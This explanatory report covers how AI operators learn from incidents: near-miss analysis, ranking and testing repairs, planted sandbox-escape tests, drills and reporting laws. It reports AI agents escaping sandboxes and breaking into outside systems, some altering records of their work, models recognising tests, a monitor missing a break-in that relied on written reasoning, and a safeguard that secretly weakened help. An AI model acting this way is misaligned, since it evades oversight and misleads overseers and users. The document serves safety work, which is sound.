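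The nuclear programme began with crude models. The first ones used standard diagrams for each of two reactor types, with only four kinds of starting event, and ignored most differences between plants. In 1990 analysts identified 28 precursors but left another 53 potentially significant events unanalysed, because analysis was impractical or information was missing. In 1997 they identified five precursors and left no potentially significant event unanalysed. Better models explain part of this improvement, but Sattison cautions against inferring overall trends from these reports, because the methods and selection rules changed.

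This is a reasonable answer for routes that produce near misses, but it offers no protection against a route whose first use causes a disaster. It also relies on people reporting the events. US nuclear plants must do so by law, and inspectors are permanently on site to notice omissions. Most AI operators have no comparable check.

### Whether small events predict large ones

Learning from near misses makes sense only if they have something in common with serious accidents. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, made the best-known claim about that connection in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many safety managers took this to mean that reducing the small accidents would reduce the serious ones in the same proportion.

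Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, disputes this in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Heinrich's original records are not available, so nobody can check the ratio, and Manuele cites insurance data in which small claims fell much faster than the most expensive ones. The assumption can mislead, as it did at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005 despite a low rate of personal injuries. Measures that prevent falls and cut hands do little to prevent an explosion, and the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the injury rate had not given a true picture of the danger.

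An AI operator could make the same mistake. Suppose most of its incidents involve agents overwriting temporary files. Fixing that would sharply reduce the monthly total, but the risk of an agent sending customer records to a stranger would stay the same if different safeguards control it.

Defenders of near-miss reporting reply that the critics have refuted only the fixed ratio. In *Accident versus near miss causation* (2004), Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf separate that ratio from the claim that near misses and accidents have similar causes. They compared British railway incidents that had led to injury, to damage or to neither. Only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency between these groups. This partly supports the claim about causes within one industry, although a study can fail to detect real differences if some types of cause are rare.

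Precursor analysis also doesn't depend on Heinrich's ratio. It assesses whether each event could have led to a particular serious outcome, and gives little or no weight to events that were very unlikely to. That is why Hunter could report that two precursors carried more risk than the other 72 combined. The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in pass this test, because several of them involved the package server through which the agents later reached the internet. They are easier to recognise now than they were in May 2026, when OpenAI had many other events to consider. An operator reviewing a small event can apply the test in advance by naming the serious harm it might have led to and the safeguards that would have had to fail next. If staff can't name any such harm, the event is weak evidence about the risk of a disaster, however often it happens.

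## Repairing a safeguard and checking the repair

An operator can use a ranking to decide which safeguard to work on first, but not how to repair it. At the fictional wholesaler, an agent tried to send one customer the details of all 8,200 customers. The review found that the output filter ignored attachments, nothing limited access to customer records, and a manager had turned off human approval. Each finding suggests a different repair.

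### Four kinds of repair

The wholesaler could make the filter read attachments, which would quickly fix the fault it found but close only that gap. It could instead strengthen the filter by having it compare whatever the agent is about to send with what the employee asked for. That would catch more kinds of mistake and probably block more ordinary email. It could add a safeguard, such as credentials that give the agent access only to the record of the customer concerned. Or it could withdraw the agent's ability to send email, so that the agent drafts emails and employees send them.

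Fixing the fault is usually enough when the possible harm is small or other safeguards would contain it. If one more failure would be intolerable and no other safeguard would contain the harm, the operator should withdraw the function until a better repair is ready. An extra safeguard is worth adding only if it catches attempts that the existing ones miss.

Switching human approval back on takes almost no effort, but the wholesaler should first ask why the manager turned it off. If employees were getting too many requests, somebody will turn it off again.

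Before withdrawing a function, the operator should write down what evidence would justify restoring it. Otherwise, the operator may restore it because of pressure to resume work. US federal guidance of October 2026 also gives advice on this decision.

### Strong and weak actions

Hospitals have long faced the same choice. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed a ranking of repairs called the action hierarchy, and the National Patient Safety Foundation published a version of it in *RCA²: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015). Actions generally rank higher the less they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. The last column of the table below lists similar actions for an AI operator.

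| Strength | Hospital actions | AI counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Changing the building or equipment, making the error physically impossible, simplifying the process | Removing a credential, cutting a network connection |
| Intermediate | Checklists, redundancy, software changes, lighter workloads | Adding a second classifier, reducing the number of permission prompts |
| Weaker | Training, warnings, new policies, double checks | Telling staff to read prompts carefully, adding a warning to the prompt |

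The foundation recommends that every review produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 reviews of serious events in public hospitals in Victoria, Australia, in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (2018). They rated 8% of the recommendations strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. 72% of the reviews had no strong recommendation.

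In *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017), Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues examined 302 reviews from eight years at one American academic institution. Training was the most common solution, and several types of event recurred despite repeated reviews. Reviewers may favour weak actions such as training because they can order them without anyone else's budget or consent.

Neither study shows that stronger actions would have prevented the repeat events, and the hierarchy is based more on engineering judgement than on trials. Wood and Wiegmann (2020), in *Beyond the corrective action hierarchy*, also object that strong fixes made one event at a time can leave the underlying conditions unchanged. At the wholesaler, narrower credentials would protect customer records, but it would still be nobody's job to recheck safeguards when an agent gains a new tool.

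Retraining a model is hard to place in the hierarchy because it changes the component itself, as a redesign does, but leaves the model able to take the harmful action. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic's customer documentation states that a model's behaviour is not a security control and recommends limiting an agent's network access to the destinations it needs.

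### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Both companies published repair plans in August 2026, after their agents broke into outside systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its tests had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the environment. The company has since built a classifier that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

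Anthropic widened its repairs in October, when it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Search Engine Journal reports that the company suspended live internet access in all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring is reliable. The earlier suspension covered only cybersecurity tests and some other high-risk ones.

OpenAI organised its plan into containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. One new rule reverses the burden of proof that let a test continue in June. When a serious alert reaches the safety, security and research teams, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

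| Change | Weakness it answers | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real-time classifier | Anthropic reviewed most tests only afterwards, from a sample of transcripts | It "reliably" catches the July break-ins in replays, with no figures given |
| Anthropic: stronger sandboxes for high-risk cybersecurity tests | A model might exploit a flaw in the sandbox itself | None in the August post |
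| Anthropic: checking before each test that the sandbox is sealed and the task solvable | A misconfiguration had left tests connected to the internet, and impossible tasks encourage agents to look elsewhere | None in the August post |
| Anthropic: no live internet in internal evaluations | Models acted on real websites, and weeks passed before anyone noticed | New blocking measures stopped every reported case when Anthropic tested them |
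| OpenAI: two independent layers of network isolation, and hardened shared services | One shared server gave agents a route to the internet | None in the August report |
| OpenAI: monitoring of models' reasoning in training and evaluations | Earlier monitoring concentrated on internal coding | An estimate that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |
| OpenAI: penalties for unsafe behaviour during training, and thresholds for intervening | Training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings | None in the August report |
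| OpenAI: escalation triggers and named decision-makers | Staff saw warnings but did not stop the tests | None in the August report |

None of these results compares a failure rate before and after a repair. In the replays, the companies tested their own safeguards on the events that had prompted the repairs. OpenAI's list of "changes made" includes a tool for halting tests quickly and a set of escalation triggers, both of which were still in development in August.

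A count of completed fixes does not show how many issues remain or whether any safeguard now fails less often. For example, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and was moving over 100 more employees to safety projects, but neither figure measures whether the repairs worked.

In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the company began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. Replaying known events only partly answers that criticism. A new event that the monitors caught without outside prompting would be better evidence.

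### Comparing failure rates before and after

An operator should first confirm that the repair is running on every route it is meant to protect. Anthropic introduced classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but they did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing the classifiers on customer traffic would not have revealed the gap.

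Suppose the operator in the invented records repairs its monitor, which misses 15% of the risky attempts that reach it, and hopes to halve that rate. The number of demands it needs in each period is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the old failure rate and *p*₂ the new one. The factor 7.85 reflects two conventional choices. The operator accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test. For a fall from 15% to 7.5%:

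7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.0694) ÷ 0.005625 ≈ 275

A slightly more exact formula gives 278, so the operator needs about 280 demands before the repair and 280 after. The monitor faces 200 demands a year, so the operator needs almost 17 months of records from each period. With only one year from each, the operator would have about a two in three chance of detecting the improvement. A comparison that finds no clear difference is therefore weak evidence that the repair failed.

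Human approval, which ranked first for improvement, is much harder to check. Showing that its failure rate had fallen from 10% to 5% would take about 430 demands in each period, and at 50 demands a year each period would last more than eight years. Larger improvements take less evidence to show, so fewer than 90 demands in each period would be enough if the monitor's failure rate fell from 15% to 3%.

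Another weakness of a long comparison is that the model, the staff and the work all change while it runs. The operator can avoid this problem by running the old and new versions at the same time and assigning sessions to them at random. This is acceptable only if the old version is safe enough to keep in use.

### Replaying past events

With fewer demands, the operator can run stored attempts through the repaired safeguard. Suppose it replays the 200 attempts that reached the monitor last year. The repaired version catches 18 of the 30 that the old one missed but misses three that the old one caught, so the misses fall from 30 to 15. If the repair made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3 would occur by chance less than twice in 1,000. If the 30 and 15 misses had instead come from two separate years of 200 attempts each, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about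 twice in 100. The replay gives stronger evidence because it tests both versions on the same attempts.

The operator should replay all 200 attempts, because replaying only the 30 misses would not show whether the repaired monitor now misses attempts the old version caught. It would also exaggerate the improvement if the monitor is a language model whose answers vary, since even the old version would probably catch some of the 30 on a second try. Running the old version again alongside the new one shows how much of the apparent improvement comes from this variation.

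The overall result of a replay can hide large differences between models. When Anthropic replayed its July break-ins through auto mode, the check would have blocked 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's session looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, and auto mode's instructions allow such exercises. Changing that instruction might therefore help more than making auto mode stricter in general.

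Anthropic also let the models continue from the point where auto mode blocked them, to see how they would react. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic ran too few of these tests to estimate how often Mythos 5 would eventually have succeeded.

### Planting test cases

Stored events run out quickly, so an operator may have to create new ones. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this for sandboxes. Siren gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside the sandbox that would help the agent finish the task.

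Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that researchers built 26 sandboxes, each with an easily found flaw, and ran six models through more than 1,700 scenarios without the safeguards of the released products. The four newest models looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32% of scenarios. They misused what they found in 0.6 to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

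The researchers then tested a repair that many operators could copy. They added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the agent's instructions, including a rule to stop and report when a task needs access the agent doesn't have. The models then reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96% less often. This effect is surprisingly large, since a hospital would class written rules as a weak action. But Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios, so an operator using that model would also need a barrier that doesn't depend on the model following the rules.

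Planted cases measure only the situations their designers chose. In Anthropic's September assessment, Claude Mythos 5.1 tried to escape a simulated sandbox in 0% of runs. Two months later, in Siren, the same model misused outside resources in 12.7% of scenarios. The tests differ in what they count and how they tempt the model, so neither result is wrong, but an operator who concluded from the first that newer training had solved the problem would have been too confident.

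Models may also recognise that a case is planted. In their written reasoning, the four newest models raised the possibility of a test in 43 to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The researchers don't know whether the newer models behaved better because of their training or because they suspected a test. An operator can reduce this problem by basing planted cases on its own incidents and mixing them into ordinary work.

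O'Rahilly and Kaviani used Siren both to tune auto mode and to test it. Anyone who does both should set aside some cases for testing only, because a safeguard will usually do better on cases its designers have already seen.

### Running drills

OpenAI's monitoring tool worked on 27 June, but people let the test continue. Replays and planted cases can test software, but checking a repair to the human response requires a drill. The operator stages a realistic alert without warning, preferably at night or at a weekend, and measures how long it takes someone to read it, find the person with authority to act, and stop the agent.

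Drills would be an easy way to test OpenAI's 30-minute rule. If ten drills all ended within the limit, the true share of late responses could still be as high as 26%, so it would take many more to establish a low failure rate. Even a few drills could reveal particular faults, such as an out-of-date phone number or a manager who doesn't know that the rule applies to them.

Staff may respond faster than usual to a drill they expect, and after too many drills they may dismiss a real alert as another one. The operator can limit both effects by varying the timing of drills and telling staff to treat every alert as real until the organiser ends the drill.

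### How repairs go wrong

A repair can be too specific to the incident that prompted it. OpenAI's fixes of 5 and 6 July blocked the routes its agents had already used, and agents were back online on 8 July. Anthropic's August classifier has a similar limit because it checks for escapes and unexpected internet access. The false tip to the Philadelphia police involved neither, since that test was supposed to run on live web pages. Reviewers can widen a repair by listing other ways to cause the same harm and testing the new safeguard against each.

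A new safeguard may share a flaw with an old one. One monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it relied on the model's written reasoning. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. Removing the reasoning everywhere would create a different gap, because the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's break-in if that model had not written about the harm it was causing. Running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it would cover both cases.

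A more sensitive monitor can also overload the people who read its alerts. Suppose an agent system takes a million actions a month, of which 100 are dangerous. The old monitor flags 80 of those and 1,000 harmless actions, and staff can review all 1,080 alerts. The new one flags 90 dangerous actions and 5,000 harmless ones. If staff can review only 1,800 alerts a month and choose them at random, they will see about 32 of the dangerous actions, down from 80. Ranking the alerts by severity would help only if the ranking is accurate.

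Pressure on reviewers weakened one of Anthropic's repairs. In spring 2026, automated checks were flagging faulty training environments faster than staff could deal with them. Anthropic stopped all changes to training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and required owners to fix the flagged environments before they could be used again. It later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

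Retraining can damage abilities that nobody is measuring. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude developed methods for reducing alignment failures, and the company rejected a method only if it degraded one of a limited set of chosen capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that the accepted methods may have harmed other capabilities, and it did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. An operator should therefore repeat its checks after the next model update, even if the repair passed them the first time.

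Repairs can also block legitimate work. Anthropic does not use its product classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations because they would flag too much of the activity being tested. Operators should measure false alarms on a sample of ordinary actions before and after every repair, and ask the people affected what they can no longer do. Users who can't get their work done may look for a tool with fewer safeguards.

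False alarms are especially hard to find when users don't know that a safeguard has acted. Claude Fable 5 originally had a safeguard that identified requests related to developing advanced language models and made its help less effective without telling the user. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised after researchers protested, and agreed to make the safeguard visible. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction. A visible safeguard at least lets users report when it has blocked the wrong request.

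## Getting incidents reported and shared

Even an operator with good records will see too few failures of its best safeguards to learn much from them. If a permission check fails once in every 10,000 demands and faces 1,000 demands a year, its operator has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure in a given year. If twenty such operators used the same check and pooled their records, they would expect two failures a year and have an 86% chance of seeing at least one. A year without failures would also be better evidence. With no failures in 1,000 demands, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, but with none in 20,000, the limit falls to 0.015%.

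The calculation works only if the twenty checks are alike and the operators share their number of demands as well as their failures. Operators can warn each other about a weakness without meeting these conditions. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the TWA crew never heard about it.

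### How other industries pool reports

The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Nuclear power and medicine chose different designs, shown here as they work in the United States:

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, voluntarily | Plant operators, by law | Hospitals, mostly voluntarily |
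| To whom | NASA, which cannot punish them | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can | Patient safety organisations, or the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals |
| Protection | NASA removes names, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations | Little, as most reports are public | Federal law keeps most analyses prepared for patient safety organisations out of lawsuits |
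| What comes back | Alerts, a monthly newsletter and a searchable database | Notices to other plants and published precursor scores | Alerts and advice |

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to collect the aviation reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over as a neutral party. A pilot who reports within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, though not if the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident.

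*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals need opposite designs. A learning system needs voluntary reports, and fines deter people from making them. Aviation therefore uses separate channels for the two goals. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, alongside its compulsory rules.

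Having several reporting channels also improves coverage. The same paper cites an estimate that the FAA's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% filed by others. For an AI incident, the developer, the company using the agent and the owner of an affected website could each supply a different part of the record.

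Nuclear reports are the most useful for studying safeguards. A company operating a US plant must state which other systems could have done the failed system's job, and precursor analysts need that information to calculate how close an event came to damaging the reactor.

Collecting reports is not enough if nobody passes on the lessons. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but it did not warn them in time. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators made the same mistake and did not correct it for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. Plant owners then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations,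 which circulates lessons privately and checks whether plants have acted on them.

Pooled incident reports changed how hospitals store potassium chloride, a drug that can stop the heart if given undiluted. In its first two years of collecting reports of serious events, the Joint Commission reviewed ten deaths from the drug. In eight of them, staff had given the concentrated form directly, usually because they mistook it for another drug in similar packaging, and the wards had kept the concentrate within reach. One hospital would rarely see more than one such death and might blame the nurse, but the pooled cases suggested that storage was the problem. In 1998 the Joint Commission advised hospitals to remove the concentrate from wards, limiting access instead of relying on staff to read the label, and in 2003 it made this a requirement for accredited hospitals. The reports can't show how many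 deaths this prevented, because they don't record how often staff handled the drug safely.

The US health department's inspector general found in 2012 that hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often did not recognise an event as something they should report, and legal protection alone would not fix that.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

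Pilots have a personal reason to report incidents, because they can lose their licences and could die in the next accident. An engineer who watches an agent leave its sandbox has no licence to protect and faces little physical danger. The company also holds the logs and decides whether to publish them. An AI reporting scheme would need to protect the company's report as well as any employee who insists on reporting.

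Anonymity is also harder to protect for AI developers than for pilots. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report and keep most of the details. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and a description of an unusual test may be enough to identify one of them.

Aircraft designs also change more slowly than AI products. A report about a valve can remain useful for decades, while a report about a classifier may be out of date after the next update. Lessons about shared credentials, ignored alerts or missing access limits should last longer than failure rates. Attackers can also study AI incident reports to find the next gap, whereas physical hazards to aircraft, such as mountains, don't adapt to what is published.

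The case for pooling still holds because many operators build on the same few models. A flaw in one developer's model can reach thousands of customers at once, and a single early report could protect all of them.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report a "serious incident". Sidhu and colleagues describe this as an incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't count. The deadline is two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for most other cases.

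The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 will therefore have little practical effect before the end of 2027.

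Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it says pose "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which OpenAI and several other developers have signed, adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks in which the model was involved. Under the code, the first report can be short. Developers then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

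The code also comes closest to specifying the record that an analyst of safeguards needs. A report should include a root-cause analysis covering any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A near miss alone doesn't trigger a report, but the developer should include data on near misses that appear connected to a serious incident.

### State laws and federal guidance

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

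1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
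4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone is hurt, so the law excludes most near misses. The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it does not have to describe any safeguard. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of anonymised and combined information, which is unlikely to help another developer choose a repair.

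New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adopts California's definition but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state whose law on advanced AI covers incident reporting.

The broadest definition of an incident is in the voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 16 October 2026. The practices concern agents in training and evaluation, though deployers can use them too. According to the National Law Review, they define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator has imposed. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies invite developers to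 share both, after making any legally required reports.

An event can qualify as an incident without harming an outsider. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department site. Officials processed none of them. The event would probably fall outside California's law, but it looks much like the control incidents the federal practices describe.

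"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example by planting instructions in a web page. This helps separate attacks from cases where an agent departs from its task on its own, but it would bias a count of safeguard failures. If an input filter misses the planted text and the agent follows it, the filter has failed, yet the event is not primarily a control incident. Anyone estimating the filter's failure rate would have to combine control incident reports with ordinary cybersecurity reports.

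The practices also cover resuming work after an incident. Operators should first check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown tools work, replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, and document the risk they are accepting. These steps could have delayed OpenAI's restart in July, which came two days after staff discovered the compromised server.

| Rule | Trigger | Near misses | Deadline | Must the report describe safeguards? |
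|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm linked to a high-risk system | No | 2, 10 or 15 days | Not specifically, but the draft template asks what went wrong and why |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Only if connected to a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for the first report | Yes, including failures |
| California SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Mostly no | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No |
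| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same definition as California | Mostly no | 72 hours | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incident | Yes | None for voluntary reports | Partly, through the explanation of what the agent did |

The rules in the table would not have required the fictional wholesaler to report the email that nearly exposed 8,200 customers. The state laws and the code of practice apply to developers, and an agent that sends invoices isn't a high-risk system. Privacy law might have required a report if the file had arrived, but because no harm occurred, the event would have stayed in the wholesaler's own log.

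### Is federal reporting compulsory?

The White House has given conflicting accounts of whether developers must report incidents. President Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Days later, the task force called disclosure a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. On 17 October its head, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to submit recommendations.

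On 12 November, the task force's vice chair reported progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The newest step came on 3 December, when administration officials met with signers of an AI accord. Six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026, and they aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps concern supervision inside the companies and don't require them to report incidents.

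Legislation could settle what developers must report. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill with bipartisan sponsors that covers reporting and was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. California published recommendations for further AI safety laws on 18 November, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). Neither the bill nor the recommendations have changed developers' current reporting obligations.

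### Testing the rules on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of reporting rules because it was serious and well documented but caused no physical harm. California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI.

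California's four triggers suggest why the law didn't cover these incidents. Nobody died or was injured, and no known damage came near $1 billion. The closest match is the deception trigger, since some agents altered records of their work. But that trigger also requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the cases the outside researchers noticed were small experiments. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the law after Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier, broader bill. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers the narrower scope a mistake.

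Under the EU's code, a cyberattack involving a model can be reportable even if nobody is injured. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for such an attack, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use. The reporting duty less clearly covers an attack involving only an unreleased model, because the AI Act mainly regulates models on the EU market.

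The warnings of May, June and early July exposed weak safeguards before the break-in, but probably neither law required a report on any of them. The October practices would cover several of them as control incidents or near misses, if OpenAI chose to share them.

OpenAI has since asked California for a broader law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. Because of the word "could", this requirement might cover some near misses. OpenAI also wants stronger protections to stop models from getting around a developer's internal security controls. Neither measure is itself a reporting requirement, so near misses could still go unreported.

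### Private sharing between developers

Developers already have a private channel. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share three kinds of information:

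- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in models, and ways of getting past their safeguards.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or acting autonomously.

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve safeguards, monitors or tests. The Frontier Model Forum argues that this narrow scope gets useful details to the teams that can act on them. It also considers voluntary sharing better than mandatory reporting for near misses, because companies will share less if doing so exposes them to regulators. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Forum says it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

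The agreement plainly covers a newly discovered way past a filter, but none of its three categories clearly includes an organisational weakness such as an alert that staff read and dismissed, as happened at OpenAI in June. Companies that only use the models, such as the wholesaler, are not members.

The Forum publishes briefs and general updates about the arrangement. In its May brief, it claims that shared information has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it doesn't name a safeguard, describe a change or say how many reports members have exchanged. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The claim may still be true, because confidentiality is part of the design and could explain the missing detail, but outsiders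 can't compare it with a case like potassium chloride.

In the best public example so far, JFrog repaired package-server flaws that OpenAI had reported, and the fixes protect every customer who installs them. The report drew on one company's findings rather than on data pooled across companies.

According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to set up a community for sharing lessons about AI incidents and to update its main guide to incident response, but has set no deadlines.

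### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI argues that current rules don't reliably get incidents reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety elsewhere. Even the EU's rules require neither an outside investigation nor the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The brief makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
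3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage candid, early reports by testing safe harbours, which are legal protections for those who report.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that other companies learn the lessons.

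The first two would have had the most effect on the events before the Hugging Face break-in, because the law would then have covered the May and June warnings. Preserved data and an independent investigation could have explained why the June test continued, which OpenAI's own report does not explain. Better tracing would help when nobody knows whose agent caused an incident, as in one of the cases Transluce collected.

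Other proposals share parts of this plan. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) also proposes a legal duty, and draws on nuclear power, aviation and research into dangerous pathogens. CSET favours combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports to an independent body. Voluntary reports could cover events that fall outside the legal definition.

### Objections and answers

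The most serious objection is legal exposure. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show what failed, when the company knew and which safeguards fell short. Engineers elsewhere need those facts, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them too. The risk is also hard to measure. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, although experts say US law may not cover rogue agents. Relying on lawsuits gives companies a stronger reason to write less down.

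The Justice Department has set up a task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The National Law Review advises companies to consider running investigations under their lawyers' direction, so that legal privilege may protect the findings. That is sensible for a defendant, but a company may be unwilling to share a report if it could lose that privilege by doing so.

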